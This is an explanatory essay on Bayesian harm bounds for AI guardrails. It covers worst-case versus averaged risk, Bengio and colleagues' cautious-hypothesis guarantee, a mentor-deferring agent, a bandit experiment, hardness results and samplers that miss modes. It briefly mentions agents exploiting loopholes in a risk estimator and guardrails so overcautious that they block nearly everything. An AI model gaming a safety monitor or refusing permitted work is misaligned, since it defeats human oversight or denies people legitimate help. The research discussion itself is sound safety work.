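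Small risks can also add up when no hypothesis is a near-copy of another. For example, if 400 distinct hypotheses each have a posterior of 0.0025 and a harm probability of 0.79, each product is just under 0.002. None crosses a joint threshold of 0.002, although the average harm probability is 79%. In general, if none of N hypotheses crosses the threshold t, the average can still be as high as N × t. An assessor who uses a joint threshold should therefore also calculate the average, or at least know roughly how many hypotheses there are.

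### The case for each approach

A worst-case rule gives a limit that holds whichever hypothesis in the plausible set is right, and it depends less on the exact posteriors than an average does. Suppose the engineers chose their priors badly and "impurity" deserves ten times as much weight relative to the others. The average rises from 0.8% to 4.5%, while the worst case at α = 0.005 stays at 0.5. But the worst case can change sharply if a correction changes which hypotheses are in the set. At α = 0.05, the same correction brings "impurity" into the set and raises the worst case from 0.02 to 0.5.

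A worst-case rule also makes more sense when one mistake would affect many decisions. If the company has 10,000 such reactors and switches them all at once, the expected number of explosions is about 82. But the actual number would probably be about 10 if "stable" is right, 200 if "weak cooling" is, and 5,000 if "impurity" is. As with the two rockets, the average is the same as for a well-understood process that reliably destroys 82 reactors. The company could avoid much of the danger by switching one reactor first, but only if it can survive the first failure.

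The argument for averaging is that a worst-case rule can lead to choosing the more dangerous of two actions. Suppose the company could instead use a different process that explodes with probability 0.05 under every hypothesis. The rule would approve this process because 0.05 is below the limit of 0.1, but at α = 0.005 it would reject the hotter reactor, whose worst case is 0.5. If the posteriors are right, the approved process is six times as likely to explode as the reactor. Anyone who makes many unrelated decisions with the worst-case rule will suffer more disasters than someone who uses the average.

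An assessor who wants more caution can also lower the limit on the average. A limit of 0.005 would reject the hotter reactor, however the contaminants were relabelled. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) sets out a rule of this kind for AI agents that rely on stored memories. The agent may act only if the average probability of a serious loss is below a limit and the expected loss from acting is both acceptable and no greater than the loss from abstaining. Before deciding, it can run another check if the information is valuable enough to justify it.

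The choice depends largely on how far the posteriors can be trusted. Few rules do better than averaging when the posteriors come from plentiful, relevant data. But if they mostly reflect a prior that the engineers could easily have set ten times higher or lower, an average of 0.8% is much less reassuring than it looks.

The product rule is also useful to an assessor who decides by the average, because it shows where the risk comes from. "Impurity" accounts for 55% of the average, so it would be the most probable explanation if the reactor exploded. Testing the mixture for contaminants is cheap, and finding none would cut the average from 0.8% to about 0.4%.

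### Hypotheses that condemn everything

Anyone can invent a contrived hypothesis in which a given action causes harm, such as one in which the seals fail on the next flight. A rule that used the highest harm probability across every conceivable hypothesis would therefore forbid everything. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, and note that even an arbitrarily large dataset may not rule out some simple theories that classify harmless actions as harmful.

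Cohen and Hutter show why more data may not help. They consider an idealised reward-seeking agent and a hypothesis that matches the true world exactly until some event first happens, after which all reward is zero forever. Before the event, the hypothesis predicts every observation as well as the truth does, so the ratio of their posteriors stays the same. If the event is an explosion, the agent benefits from taking the hypothesis seriously. But the event could equally be the first time anyone paints the control room blue, and ordinary experience will never count against that version either.

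Bengio considers it much less dangerous to include a false hypothesis than to miss a true one, since the false one only makes the system more cautious than necessary. That is right for a single decision, but if a guardrail blocks nearly everything, its owners will be tempted to switch it off.

One reply is to use a cut-off. With a high enough α or a low enough β, the blue control room drops out of the plausible set because its prior was tiny. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett, which found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful. But a cut-off removes improbable hypotheses whether or not they are silly. At α = 0.05 it also removes "impurity", which is a sensible worry for a chemist. The cut-off therefore works only to the extent that the prior gives silly hypotheses lower probability than sensible ones.

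Another reply is to compare the action with not acting, as Ord and colleagues did with the dropped pencil. The hypothesis that painting the control room blue causes disaster has a mirror image, in which leaving it unpainted does. If the two are equally probable, they cancel in an average. But a worst-case rule with both in its plausible set cannot choose between painting and not painting, because each has a worst case close to certain disaster. Subtracting the risk of inaction within each hypothesis doesn't help, because each option still looks terrible under one of them. This reply therefore works much better for averages, and the 2026 guardrail from Bengio and colleagues compares an averaged risk with the risk of abstaining.

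Cohen and Hutter's own answer is to give the agent a trusted mentor, either a person or an existing policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent finds the plan with the highest worst-case reward across the hypotheses it considers plausible. If that reward is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also sometimes defers when the mentor might do much better. To decide, it samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates the reward the mentor would expect to get if both were true. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin.

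The mentor can supply evidence that ordinary experience could not. If the mentor paints the control room blue and rewards continue, the agent drops the doomsday hypothesis, which gave that outcome a probability of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of asking for help falls towards zero. Their proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's real policy are both among the hypotheses the agent considers.

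They also prove a safety result. Take any event that has not yet happened and whose occurrence the agent's hypotheses are rich enough to detect. If w is the prior of the doomsday hypothesis for that event, then the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

With w = 0.001 and β = 0.99999, that is 99%. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but they do have to trust the mentor, who can still cause it.

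The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays 0.5, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, so it can improve only by choosing better among actions the mentor might take. The performance results cover only the long run and don't limit how long the agent will keep asking the mentor for help. Cohen and Hutter also offer no practical algorithm for complex environments.

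A mentor is most useful when somebody already knows from experience that an action is safe. An engineer who has run the same mixture hot at another plant could settle the company's question in an afternoon. Nobody could have settled the question about the O-rings that way before the Challenger launch, because the only way to get the experience was to launch.

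## What the most cautious plausible hypothesis guarantees

When nobody has tried an action before, an assessor has to rely on what the hypotheses predict about it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a suitably cautious hypothesis predicts a probability of harm at least as high as the true one. The true probability is the one given by the hypothesis that actually generates the data. The assessor doesn't have to know which hypothesis that is, but it has to be among those the assessor considers.

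### Independent data from a fixed source

The easiest case is data like repeated rolls of one die, where every observation comes from the same source and none affects the others. Suppose that no two hypotheses make identical predictions about such data, and that the true hypothesis has a prior above zero. A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 then implies that the posterior of the true hypothesis almost surely tends to 1 as observations accumulate. The true hypothesis therefore almost surely has the highest posterior from some finite number of observations onward.

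From then on, the product rule is safe. Let p\* and h\* be the posterior and harm probability of the truth, and let p and h be those of the cautious hypothesis, which has the largest product of the two. Then

p\* × h ≥ p × h ≥ p\* × h\*

The first inequality holds because the truth has the highest posterior, and the second because the cautious hypothesis has the highest product. Dividing by p\* gives h ≥ h\*.

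Before that point, the rule can underestimate the danger. In the reactor example, it picks "impurity", which predicts an explosion with probability 0.5, but the true probability is 0.99 if "breakdown" is correct. The rule would give the right probability once the posterior of "breakdown" had grown about 4.5-fold relative to that of "impurity", long before "breakdown" became the most probable hypothesis. So the rule sometimes needs less data than the theorem requires.

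Nobody can tell from the data whether the true hypothesis is now permanently the most probable. How long it takes to get there depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small when two hypotheses make similar predictions. Suppose each shuttle flight in mild weather damages a seal with probability 6% under "cold limit" and 5% under "no effect". If "cold limit" is true, the log-odds rise by about 0.001 per flight on average. NASA had 23 flights, but overcoming odds of 3 to 1 against "cold limit" would take roughly 1,100 on average, and bad luck could make it take many more.

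### Data that depend on earlier choices

A system that acts in the world partly determines what it sees next, so its data are rarely independent draws from a fixed source. As a result, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis may never approach 1, but Bengio and colleagues show that it is still unlikely to fall very far.

Their proof follows the inverse of that posterior:

W = 1 / (posterior of the truth)

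W is large when the evidence has left the true hypothesis with a low posterior probability. It is also a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value is never higher than its current value. For example, suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior of 0.2, so that W is 5, and a single rival has the other 0.8. A warning light comes on with probability 0.6 under the true hypothesis and 0.3 under the rival. If the light comes on, the posterior of the true hypothesis rises to 1/3 and W falls to 3. If it stays off, the posterior falls to 1/8 and W rises to 8. Since the true hypothesis generates the data, the expected next value of W is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5, which equals its current value.

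The same thing happens with any number of hypotheses. Let T(z) be the probability that the truth gives to the next observation z, and M(z) the average over all hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule gives

new W = old W × M(z) / T(z)

The expected value of the ratio is the sum, over all observations z that are possible under the truth, of the ratio times T(z), the probability of z. T(z) cancels, leaving the sum of M(z) over those observations. That sum can't exceed 1, so W does not rise in expectation. W falls in expectation if the rivals assign some probability to observations that are impossible under the truth.

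Ville's inequality then limits the chance that such a quantity ever becomes very large. Bengio and colleagues explain it by treating W as a share price. An investor buys at the starting price and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 1/δ times that, where δ is a small number such as 0.01. If this happened with a probability above δ, the investor would make money on average. But an investor can't make money on average from a share whose price isn't expected to rise, so the probability is at most δ.

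W reaches 1/δ times its starting value exactly when the posterior of the truth falls to δ times its prior. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below

δ × w

where w is the prior of the truth. If w is 0.2 and δ is 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that the posterior never falls below 0.002. This covers every moment at once, so an assessor can check after each observation without weakening the guarantee.

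In general, nobody can improve on this limit by much. Suppose the true hypothesis assigns a 1% chance to the first light being red, a rival assigns it 100%, and the two make identical predictions afterwards. The light will be red 1% of the time, and when it is, the true hypothesis, if its prior is small, drops to about a hundredth of that prior and stays there.

### Turning this into a limit on harm

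If the posterior of the truth is at least δ × w, a limit on its harm probability follows almost immediately. Its product p\* × h\* can't exceed the largest product on the list, so

h\* ≤ (largest p × h) / (δ × w)

Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound. For the reactor, the largest product is 0.0045. With w = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the true explosion probability is 0.0045 / 0.01 = 0.45. With w = 0.05, the limit rises to 1.8, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

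The assessor can still use the weak bound to set a joint threshold. To keep the true harm probability within a limit L, the assessor should reject any action for which a product exceeds L × δ × w. For the reactor, with L = 0.1, w = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.001. The threshold of 0.002 in the earlier example would protect the company only if the true hypothesis had a prior of at least 0.4.

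The α-set gives a stronger result. It contains every hypothesis whose posterior is at least α, so if

α < δ × w

the truth stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is there, the highest harm probability in the set can't be lower than h\*. With w = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, an α just under 0.01 keeps "stable" and "weak cooling". The limit is then 0.02, compared with 0.45 from the weak bound.

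Leaving out "impurity" is acceptable because, if it were true and had started with a prior of 0.2, the data would have pushed its posterior as low as 0.009 less than 5% of the time. The result does not cover a true hypothesis with a prior below 0.2. If the engineers want to cover hypotheses with priors down to 0.02, they have to set α below 0.001. The set then contains all four hypotheses, and the limit rises to 0.99.

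The probability 1 − δ is taken over all the histories that the truth could produce. It doesn't mean that an approval is 95% likely to be correct given the data the engineers now have. To calculate that probability, they would need the posterior itself.

### The price of a small prior

To choose α, an assessor needs some idea of w. Under Bengio's simplicity prior, a 100-bit hypothesis has a prior probability of about 2^−100, or 8 × 10^−31. With δ = 0.01, α must be below about 8 × 10^−33. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of ordinary text, and a realistic model of a chemical plant would be far longer. If the model filled one megabyte, α would need about 2.4 million zeros after the decimal point.

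Such a small α admits almost any contrived hypothesis that copies the truth but adds that the next action will cause a disaster. If the addition takes k bits to describe, the copy's posterior stays at 2^−k times that of the truth. Even when the truth has nearly all the posterior, an α of 8 × 10^−33 admits any such copy whose addition takes up to about 106 bits. A great many imaginary disasters can be described in 106 bits, so the guardrail could reject nearly every action.

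When the true hypothesis has a small prior weight w, averaging over all hypotheses gives a much better limit on prediction error than relying on the single most probable one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), who introduced the α-set in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, compared the usual limits for the two methods. The limit grows with the logarithm of 1/w for averaging and with 1/w for the single most probable hypothesis. If w is 2^-100, these are about 69 and 10^30, ignoring constant factors. The limits they prove for their own method grow with roughly the fourth power of 1/w, and they don't know whether a better rate is possible.

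The method learns to imitate a person. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the α-set gives to the person choosing it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the person to choose instead.

In a toy test, the imitator worked for a travel agency with three fussy clients who wanted restaurant recommendations. It had 531,441 equally probable hypotheses about the employee it was imitating. With α = 10^−14, the chance that the true hypothesis would ever leave the set was at most about 5 in a billion. Over 20 runs, the system asked for help an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of recommendations, and no client quit. The theoretical limit was too loose to be useful here, since it guaranteed only that the sum of the cubed query probabilities would stay below about 2 × 10^50.

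A tiny α was practical here because the hypotheses disagreed about ordinary requests, so the data soon eliminated most of them. None of the hypotheses matched the truth except for an added disaster. Even so, the system remained cautious. After 1,000 time steps in one run, it gave one recommendation a probability of 0.11, half the probability that the best-supported hypothesis gave it.

Early data can also make a larger α acceptable. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the person make all the choices at first, then treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. If each observation is one that half the remaining weight gets badly wrong, the true hypothesis's posterior probability roughly doubles every time. About 100 observations could then raise it from 2^−100 to a substantial value. The worst case is a large group of hypotheses that each make one mistake, all at different times, because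 each observation eliminates only one of them. Early data from a cool reactor would also do little to distinguish hypotheses that differ only when it is hot.

An assessor who trusts the prior can also limit the risk without guessing w, the prior probability of the true hypothesis. If a hypothesis with prior w is true, the chance that it ever leaves the α-set is at most α/w. Since no chance exceeds 1, multiplying this chance by w gives at most α or w, whichever is smaller. Adding these figures for all the hypotheses gives an upper limit on the overall chance that the true hypothesis ever leaves the set. For 1,000 equally probable hypotheses and α = 0.00001, that limit is 1%. But this overall chance is an average over the prior, so the limit offers little assurance if the designers gave the real danger far too little weight.

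### What the proofs assume

The true hypothesis must be on the list and have a prior above zero. Otherwise δ × w is zero, and no positive α is small enough. The posterior may also never converge. If the list contains a coin biased towards heads and another equally biased towards tails, but the real coin is fair, the evidence will keep switching between strongly favouring one and strongly favouring the other.

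The list must also be countable, meaning that someone could number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on. A separate hypothesis for every failure rate between 0 and 1 would break this condition, and each exact rate would normally have a prior of zero. Other theorems cover such cases. For example, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the posterior concentrates around the true value for many well-behaved families of models. But to use the α-set bound, an assessor would have to replace the continuous range with a grid of rates, and the true rate would probably lie between two grid points.

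The proofs use exact posteriors and exact harm probabilities. A small error in the posteriors is manageable, because if no estimate is too low by more than a factor of ten, making α ten times smaller keeps the truth in the set. But a neural network may give a plausible hypothesis almost no weight, and a modest safety margin won't correct that. Bengio and colleagues list approximation error as an open problem. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator, since it would propose the actions whose danger the estimator misses.

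The guarantee requires harm to be a yes-or-no event to which each hypothesis assigns a probability. It also requires the data to be generated by the true hypothesis, and this condition no longer holds once the gas sensor fails during a leak.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms, known as a bandit. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a hypothesis, and the agent starts out considering them all equally likely. Because the same list applies to every arm, pulling one arm also gives the agent information about the others.

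The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit, which is about the average reward of the best arm on a typical machine. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals the limit causes an explosion half the time. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with its safety. An episode ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

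Each guardrail rejected an arm if its estimate of the explosion probability exceeded a limit, C. One used the product rule, one used the highest probability in the α-set, and one used the average. The fourth used the true hidden list, to show what perfect knowledge would achieve. The researchers measured the mean rewards and deaths over 10,000 episodes for different values of C.

Even the cheating guardrail had a high death rate at C = 0.1, though it nearly eliminated deaths when C was small enough. If every pull had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls would be about 93%. All the harm bounds have this limitation because they limit the risk of each action, so someone still has to work out how the risks add up.

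With α close to 1, the α-set guardrail rejected few arms and the agent often died. Taking more risk increased its reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 it died so early that its reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, even at the larger values of C, so deaths and rewards were both low. The product rule was similarly cautious, even though the data in this experiment were not independent and different hidden lists could make identical predictions.

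The average guardrail had no deaths when C was small. At larger values of C it often let the agent die, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail. At middle values of α, the α-set guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. So the experiment doesn't show that the α-set is better than averaging. The test also favoured the average, because the hidden list came from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. The experiment did not test a wrong prior, which is where a worst-case rule has more to offer.

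The researchers then had an agent choose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections or deaths, and compared the highest probability in the α-set with the true one. Here w is 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. The highest probability in the set was still at least as high as the true one much more often than the theorem guarantees. But this good overall record came from the safer arms, and for arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an underestimate.

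Tuning α by trial and error can produce a guardrail that overestimates the risk of most actions but underestimates it for most of the dangerous ones, which are the only ones it needs to stop. Testers should therefore report its errors on dangerous actions separately. An α below δ × w avoids the problem in theory, because the bound then covers every action at once. Here, with δ = 0.05, that means an α below about 0.00005, but values near zero made the guardrail reject almost everything.

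### Criticism and later work

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the harm bound is close to circular. To know that the true hypothesis is on the list, someone would have to verify that the system's model of the world is adequate, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the guarantee. The objection deserves an answer, although the essay is a weak source. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models.

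Designers can include the truth on the list without recognising it, although nobody can confirm from the data that it is there. Bengio describes the requirement as a "sufficiently broad prior", and a list of all computer programs would include any world that a program can describe. Cohen and colleagues give such a list as an example, and suggest restricting it to programs that run quickly so that a computer could in principle carry out their method. The remaining difficulty is that the truth may have a very small prior. As the 100-bit example shows, this can make the guarantee too cautious to use, even with enough computing power to run the method.

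The essay also slightly overstates its case when it says that the guarantee has no approximate version for when the true hypothesis is not on the list. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the posterior can then concentrate on the listed hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth. But a hypothesis can predict the data well and still be badly wrong about harm, so this approximate result for the posterior does not preserve the limit on harm.

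*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses the same supermartingale argument for a system that keeps adjusting a threshold as data arrive. Its proof bounds the probability that the system's expected loss ever exceeds a set level. It does not bound the probability of harm under an unknown hypothesis.

The 2026 guardrail paper by Bengio and colleagues also answers a different question. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that adds more than a set amount of risk even behind its guardrail:

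P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper sorts randomly initialised predictors into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of R = 10^−9 and C = 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Nobody can directly compute either number in practice. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior instead of the truth, so it does not help if the posterior underestimates a hazard.

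## Why the search is hard

An assessor with four hypotheses about a reactor can find the cautious one by multiplying four pairs of numbers. A realistic list of hypotheses is far too long for that, and the harm may be too rare to show up in simulations. An approximate search can also miss a plausible hypothesis without any sign of the error. Much of the work must be repeated for each proposed action.

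### Guessing and counting

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but there may be exponentially many candidates. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of some on-off switches makes a given logical formula true. Checking one setting is easy, but 100 switches have about 10^30 settings, and no known method avoids exponential work in the worst case.

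The standard problem for the class PP is MAJSAT, which involves counting whether more than half of the settings make the formula true, so no single setting can prove the answer. Random sampling doesn't always help either. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) notes that the majority can exceed half by an exponentially small margin, which a sample may not detect.

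NP^PP combines the two. In its standard problem, E-MAJSAT, the task is to set some of the switches so that the formula is true for most settings of the rest. Even checking a guess requires counting the settings that make the formula true. The search for a dangerous hypothesis has the same form, since it involves guessing a hypothesis and then adding up the probabilities of all the scenarios in which it leads to harm.

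*Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2004) makes this precise for Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. The MAP problem is to decide whether a chosen group of variables can be given values such that the joint probability of those values and the evidence exceeds a given number. If the chosen variables describe the hypothesis, and the evidence is the data plus the harm event, this is Bengio's joint threshold test with the threshold multiplied by P(D). Park and Darwiche proved that MAP is NP^PP-complete, which means it is in NP^PP and is at least as hard as any other problem in that class.

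Their proof turns any E-MAJSAT formula into a network. Suppose a simplified reactor explodes if

weak cooling AND (stuck valve OR failed alarm)

The cooling is the hypothesis, and the valve and the alarm are left to chance. Here, E-MAJSAT is the question of whether at least one setting of the cooling leads to an explosion in most of the four combinations of valve and alarm. In the network, each of the three switches has a 50% probability. One more variable represents OR and another represents AND, with tables that reproduce the logic. The evidence is "explosion".

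Each of the eight complete settings has probability 1/8. Three of the four settings with weak cooling lead to an explosion, so the joint probability of weak cooling and an explosion is 3/8. Weak cooling has probability 1/2, so "most" means a joint probability above 1/4. Since 3/8 exceeds this threshold, the answer is yes. With k switches to choose, the threshold is 1/2^(k+1). The same construction works for any formula, so a fast method for every MAP problem would also solve every problem in NP^PP quickly.

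Park and Darwiche warn that the single most probable complete story, which includes the state of every valve and alarm, usually does not contain the most probable hypothesis. Finding that story is only NP-complete, but reading the hypothesis off it repeats the mistake that made kidnapping look like the best explanation for Jack's visit to the train tracks.

Exact methods simplify a network by removing one variable at a time. For MAP, they have to sum over the scenario variables before they choose the hypothesis, which rules out many efficient orders. The amount of computation depends on a number called the width, and each extra unit of width doubles the size of the largest table. Park and Darwiche measured widths on 100 random networks of 100 variables each. The widths were 11 to 18 for computing an ordinary probability and 22 to 34 for MAP with 25 variables in the hypothesis. The upper end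 of the MAP range was far beyond what computers of the time could handle.

### Families of networks

An engineer may know only that a valve sticks between 1% and 5% of the time. A credal network represents this uncertainty by replacing each probability distribution in a Bayesian network with a set of possible ones, which gives a family of Bayesian networks. Finding the highest probability of an explosion across these networks means applying the worst-case rule with the family as the plausible set.

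Cozman, de Campos and colleagues (2012) showed in *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assessments* that this problem is also NP^PP-complete. Their proof relies on a transformation that adds variables to the network, whose values select one distribution from each set. Choosing a member of the family then becomes choosing the values of some variables, as in MAP.

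Even a small network can have an enormous number of possible combinations of distributions. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (da Rocha and Cozman, 2013) gives an example with three causes and one effect, where each variable has three values and each set of distributions has three extreme points. Each cause needs one set, and the effect needs 27, one for each combination of the causes' values. Choosing one extreme point from each of these 30 sets gives 3^30 combinations, or about 200 trillion.

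The shape of the network makes a large difference:

| Network | Probability of an event | Most probable hypothesis (MAP) | Highest probability in a credal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shape | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| At most one path between any two variables | Easy | NP-complete | NP-complete, but easy if every variable has two values |

The credal results assume strong independence, which suits cases where one ordinary network in the family is correct but nobody knows which. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) proved that under this assumption the problem is hard even for simple trees whose variables have three values. The problem becomes easy for trees under a weaker assumption, epistemic irrelevance, but the bounds can be wider.

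The search also gets easier when very few variables describe the hypothesis, because a computer can then list every hypothesis, though it still has to do a count for each. When nearly all the variables describe the hypothesis, each count is easy, but the computer has many more hypotheses to check.

### What hardness means in practice

These worst-case results make it very unlikely that one fast method works for every network, but the network for a particular reactor may still be easy to solve. Cozman and colleagues bounded the answer to within about 1% on average for credal networks with 37 two-valued variables. Yet their method failed on half of a set of densely connected networks with only 10 four-valued variables.

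Approximate methods often do well. Park and Darwiche often got accurate answers by starting from a guess and repeatedly changing one variable at a time to raise the probability. Cabañas and Antonucci (2021), in *CREPO*, tested approximations on 378 credal networks small enough to solve exactly. The most accurate had a typical error of 0.001 and ran 87 times as fast as the exact method. This method saves time by repeatedly merging two extreme distributions into their midpoint, so any error in the highest probability makes it too low, while an assessor looking for danger would prefer an error that makes it too high.

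Approximation is also hard in theory. Park and Darwiche proved that getting within any fixed factor of the MAP probability is NP-hard. But their proof depends on distinguishing a probability of zero from a probability as small as 1/2^n, where n is the number of switches. An assessor with a joint threshold of 0.002 doesn't need that distinction. Any hypothesis that crosses the threshold has a posterior above 0.002, so 5,000 independent draws from the exact posterior would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing it. The assessor could then simulate each hypothesis drawn to see how often it leads to harm.

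This shortcut needs draws from the exact posterior, which can be as hard to get as the answer itself. It also fails when the threshold is tiny. Under the weak bound, a true hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe needs a threshold below 10^−30, which is too low for random draws to work.

### When harm is rare

Even with a single trusted hypothesis, it can take a huge number of simulations to measure a small risk. Plain sampling, also called standard Monte Carlo, runs the simulator N times and reports the share of runs that end in harm. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, work out the cost. If the true probability is p, each run counts as 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

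ε = √((1 − p) / (N × p))

Solving for N gives the number of runs:

N = (1 − p) / (p × ε²)

If the probability of harm in each run is p = 10^−6, estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about N = 10^8 runs. About 100 of those runs would end in harm, and the rest would only help establish how rare it is. At one minute per run, a single computer would need about 190 years.

Seeing one failure takes fewer runs than measuring the failure rate, but the number still grows as 1/p, where p is the probability that a run fails. At p = 10^−6, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 3 million runs. With far fewer, the estimated rate is nearly always zero. After 10,000 runs, for example, there is a 99% chance of seeing no failures. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) confirms that the large number of runs is necessary, rather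 than the result of a loose inequality in the analysis.

Plain sampling's great strength is that its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of uncertain quantities or on how oddly the dangerous combinations are arranged. A model with 10,000 inputs needs no more runs than a model with two, if the probability of harm is the same.

A few hundred runs are usually enough to tell whether an action has more than a 10% chance of causing harm under a given hypothesis, so rarity matters less if that is all the assessor wants to know. It matters a great deal when people repeat the action many times. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if more than a billion people run AI agents, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run can still happen many times.

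More efficient sampling methods steer the simulations towards failure, but they need a measure of how close each run came to it. An engineer can measure how near a beam came to its breaking load, but a yes-or-no event such as "the agent deleted important data" gives no such measure. The ideal measure would be the probability that the event will happen, given the run so far. But Yang and colleagues note that at the start of a run, this is the probability the assessor wants to know. Computing it exactly means summing over every possible continuation. For GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, there are about 10^47 possible outputs of just ten tokens (word fragments).

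### Hypotheses that the sampler leaves out

Exact posteriors are usually infeasible to compute, so Bengio proposed training a neural network to approximate them. He divides the network's possible errors into three kinds.

The network may have the right hypotheses but assign them slightly wrong probabilities. If it gives "impurity" a posterior of 0.008 instead of 0.009, the average explosion probability barely changes. More training can reduce such errors, and the designers can measure them and leave a safety margin.

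The network may also include a spurious hypothesis, one that the data rule out. If that hypothesis predicts an explosion, the company may cancel a safe run. The designers have a good chance of catching the error, because they can draw hypotheses from the network and check each one against the data. Under a worst-case rule, a spurious hypothesis usually leads to excess caution. If the company averages across hypotheses instead, a spurious one that predicts no harm can lower the estimated risk. If it took half the total weight, the average explosion probability would fall from 0.8% to about 0.4%.

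The third error is the missing mode. Suppose the network gives "impurity" a probability of one in a billion instead of 0.009. The search will then almost certainly miss it, and the system will overestimate the reactor's safety with high confidence. Drawing more hypotheses from the network won't reveal the mistake, because "impurity" would turn up about once in a billion draws. Training can correct the network only after something else has suggested the hypothesis, so designers can add exploration to suggest it.

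If the same network also proposes the actions, the planner and the guardrail miss the same dangers. The planner may suggest heating the reactor because it does not account for the contaminant, and the guardrail will approve for the same reason.

The usual checks on a sampler can miss the problem. One of them, the effective sample size, compares the correct weight of each draw with the probability the sampler gave it. If the ratio is the same for every draw, the score is 1, the best possible. Suppose a sampler produces only "stable" and "weak cooling" and draws them in the correct proportion of 10 to 1. Their true posteriors are 0.90 and 0.09, and the sampler gives them 0.909 and 0.091. Both ratios are 0.99, so the score is 1. The sampler has left out only 1% of the posterior, but the two missing hypotheses account for two thirds of the average explosion probability.

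An assessor who knew the exact posteriors would notice that the ratio is 0.99, not 1. But samplers usually work with unnormalised weights, which are correct only up to an unknown constant. Finding that constant requires adding up the weights of all the hypotheses, including the missing ones.

In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) produced a much larger failure, in which the sampler reproduced only one of the target's eight separate clusters. Its effective sample size was about 0.99, though it missed 87% of the target. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way made similar mistakes. Some covered two of the eight clusters and had effective sample sizes between 0.91 and 0.97, while missing 78% to 87% of the target.

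A larger network does not necessarily prevent missed modes. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) studies a common method that fits a simpler distribution to a complicated one. Modes disappeared even when the fitted distribution was flexible enough to represent the target exactly. The optimisation procedure caused this, because it can make the centres of the fitted clusters line up or shrink a cluster's weight to zero. More computing power can therefore drive the errors towards zero, as Bengio hopes, only if the training method searches for what the network has missed.

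Xu argues that detecting a missing mode takes less computation than fixing the sampler, because detection needs only one point in each missed region and an estimate of the region's size. Xu's check starts searches from many scattered points, estimates how much probability surrounds each peak they find, and compares that with where the sampler's draws fall. On test problems with known answers, the check estimated the share of probability the sampler missed to within 0.001, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler.

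A peak can hold a lot of probability and still be hard to reach. If each search has a 1% chance of ending at a given peak, 32 searches have a 73% chance of missing it, while 1,024 have about a 0.003% chance. In one of Xu's tests, 32 searches found only four of eight peaks. Eight searches had found the same four, so the count seemed to have settled, and an estimate that was off by 0.29 wrongly passed the check.

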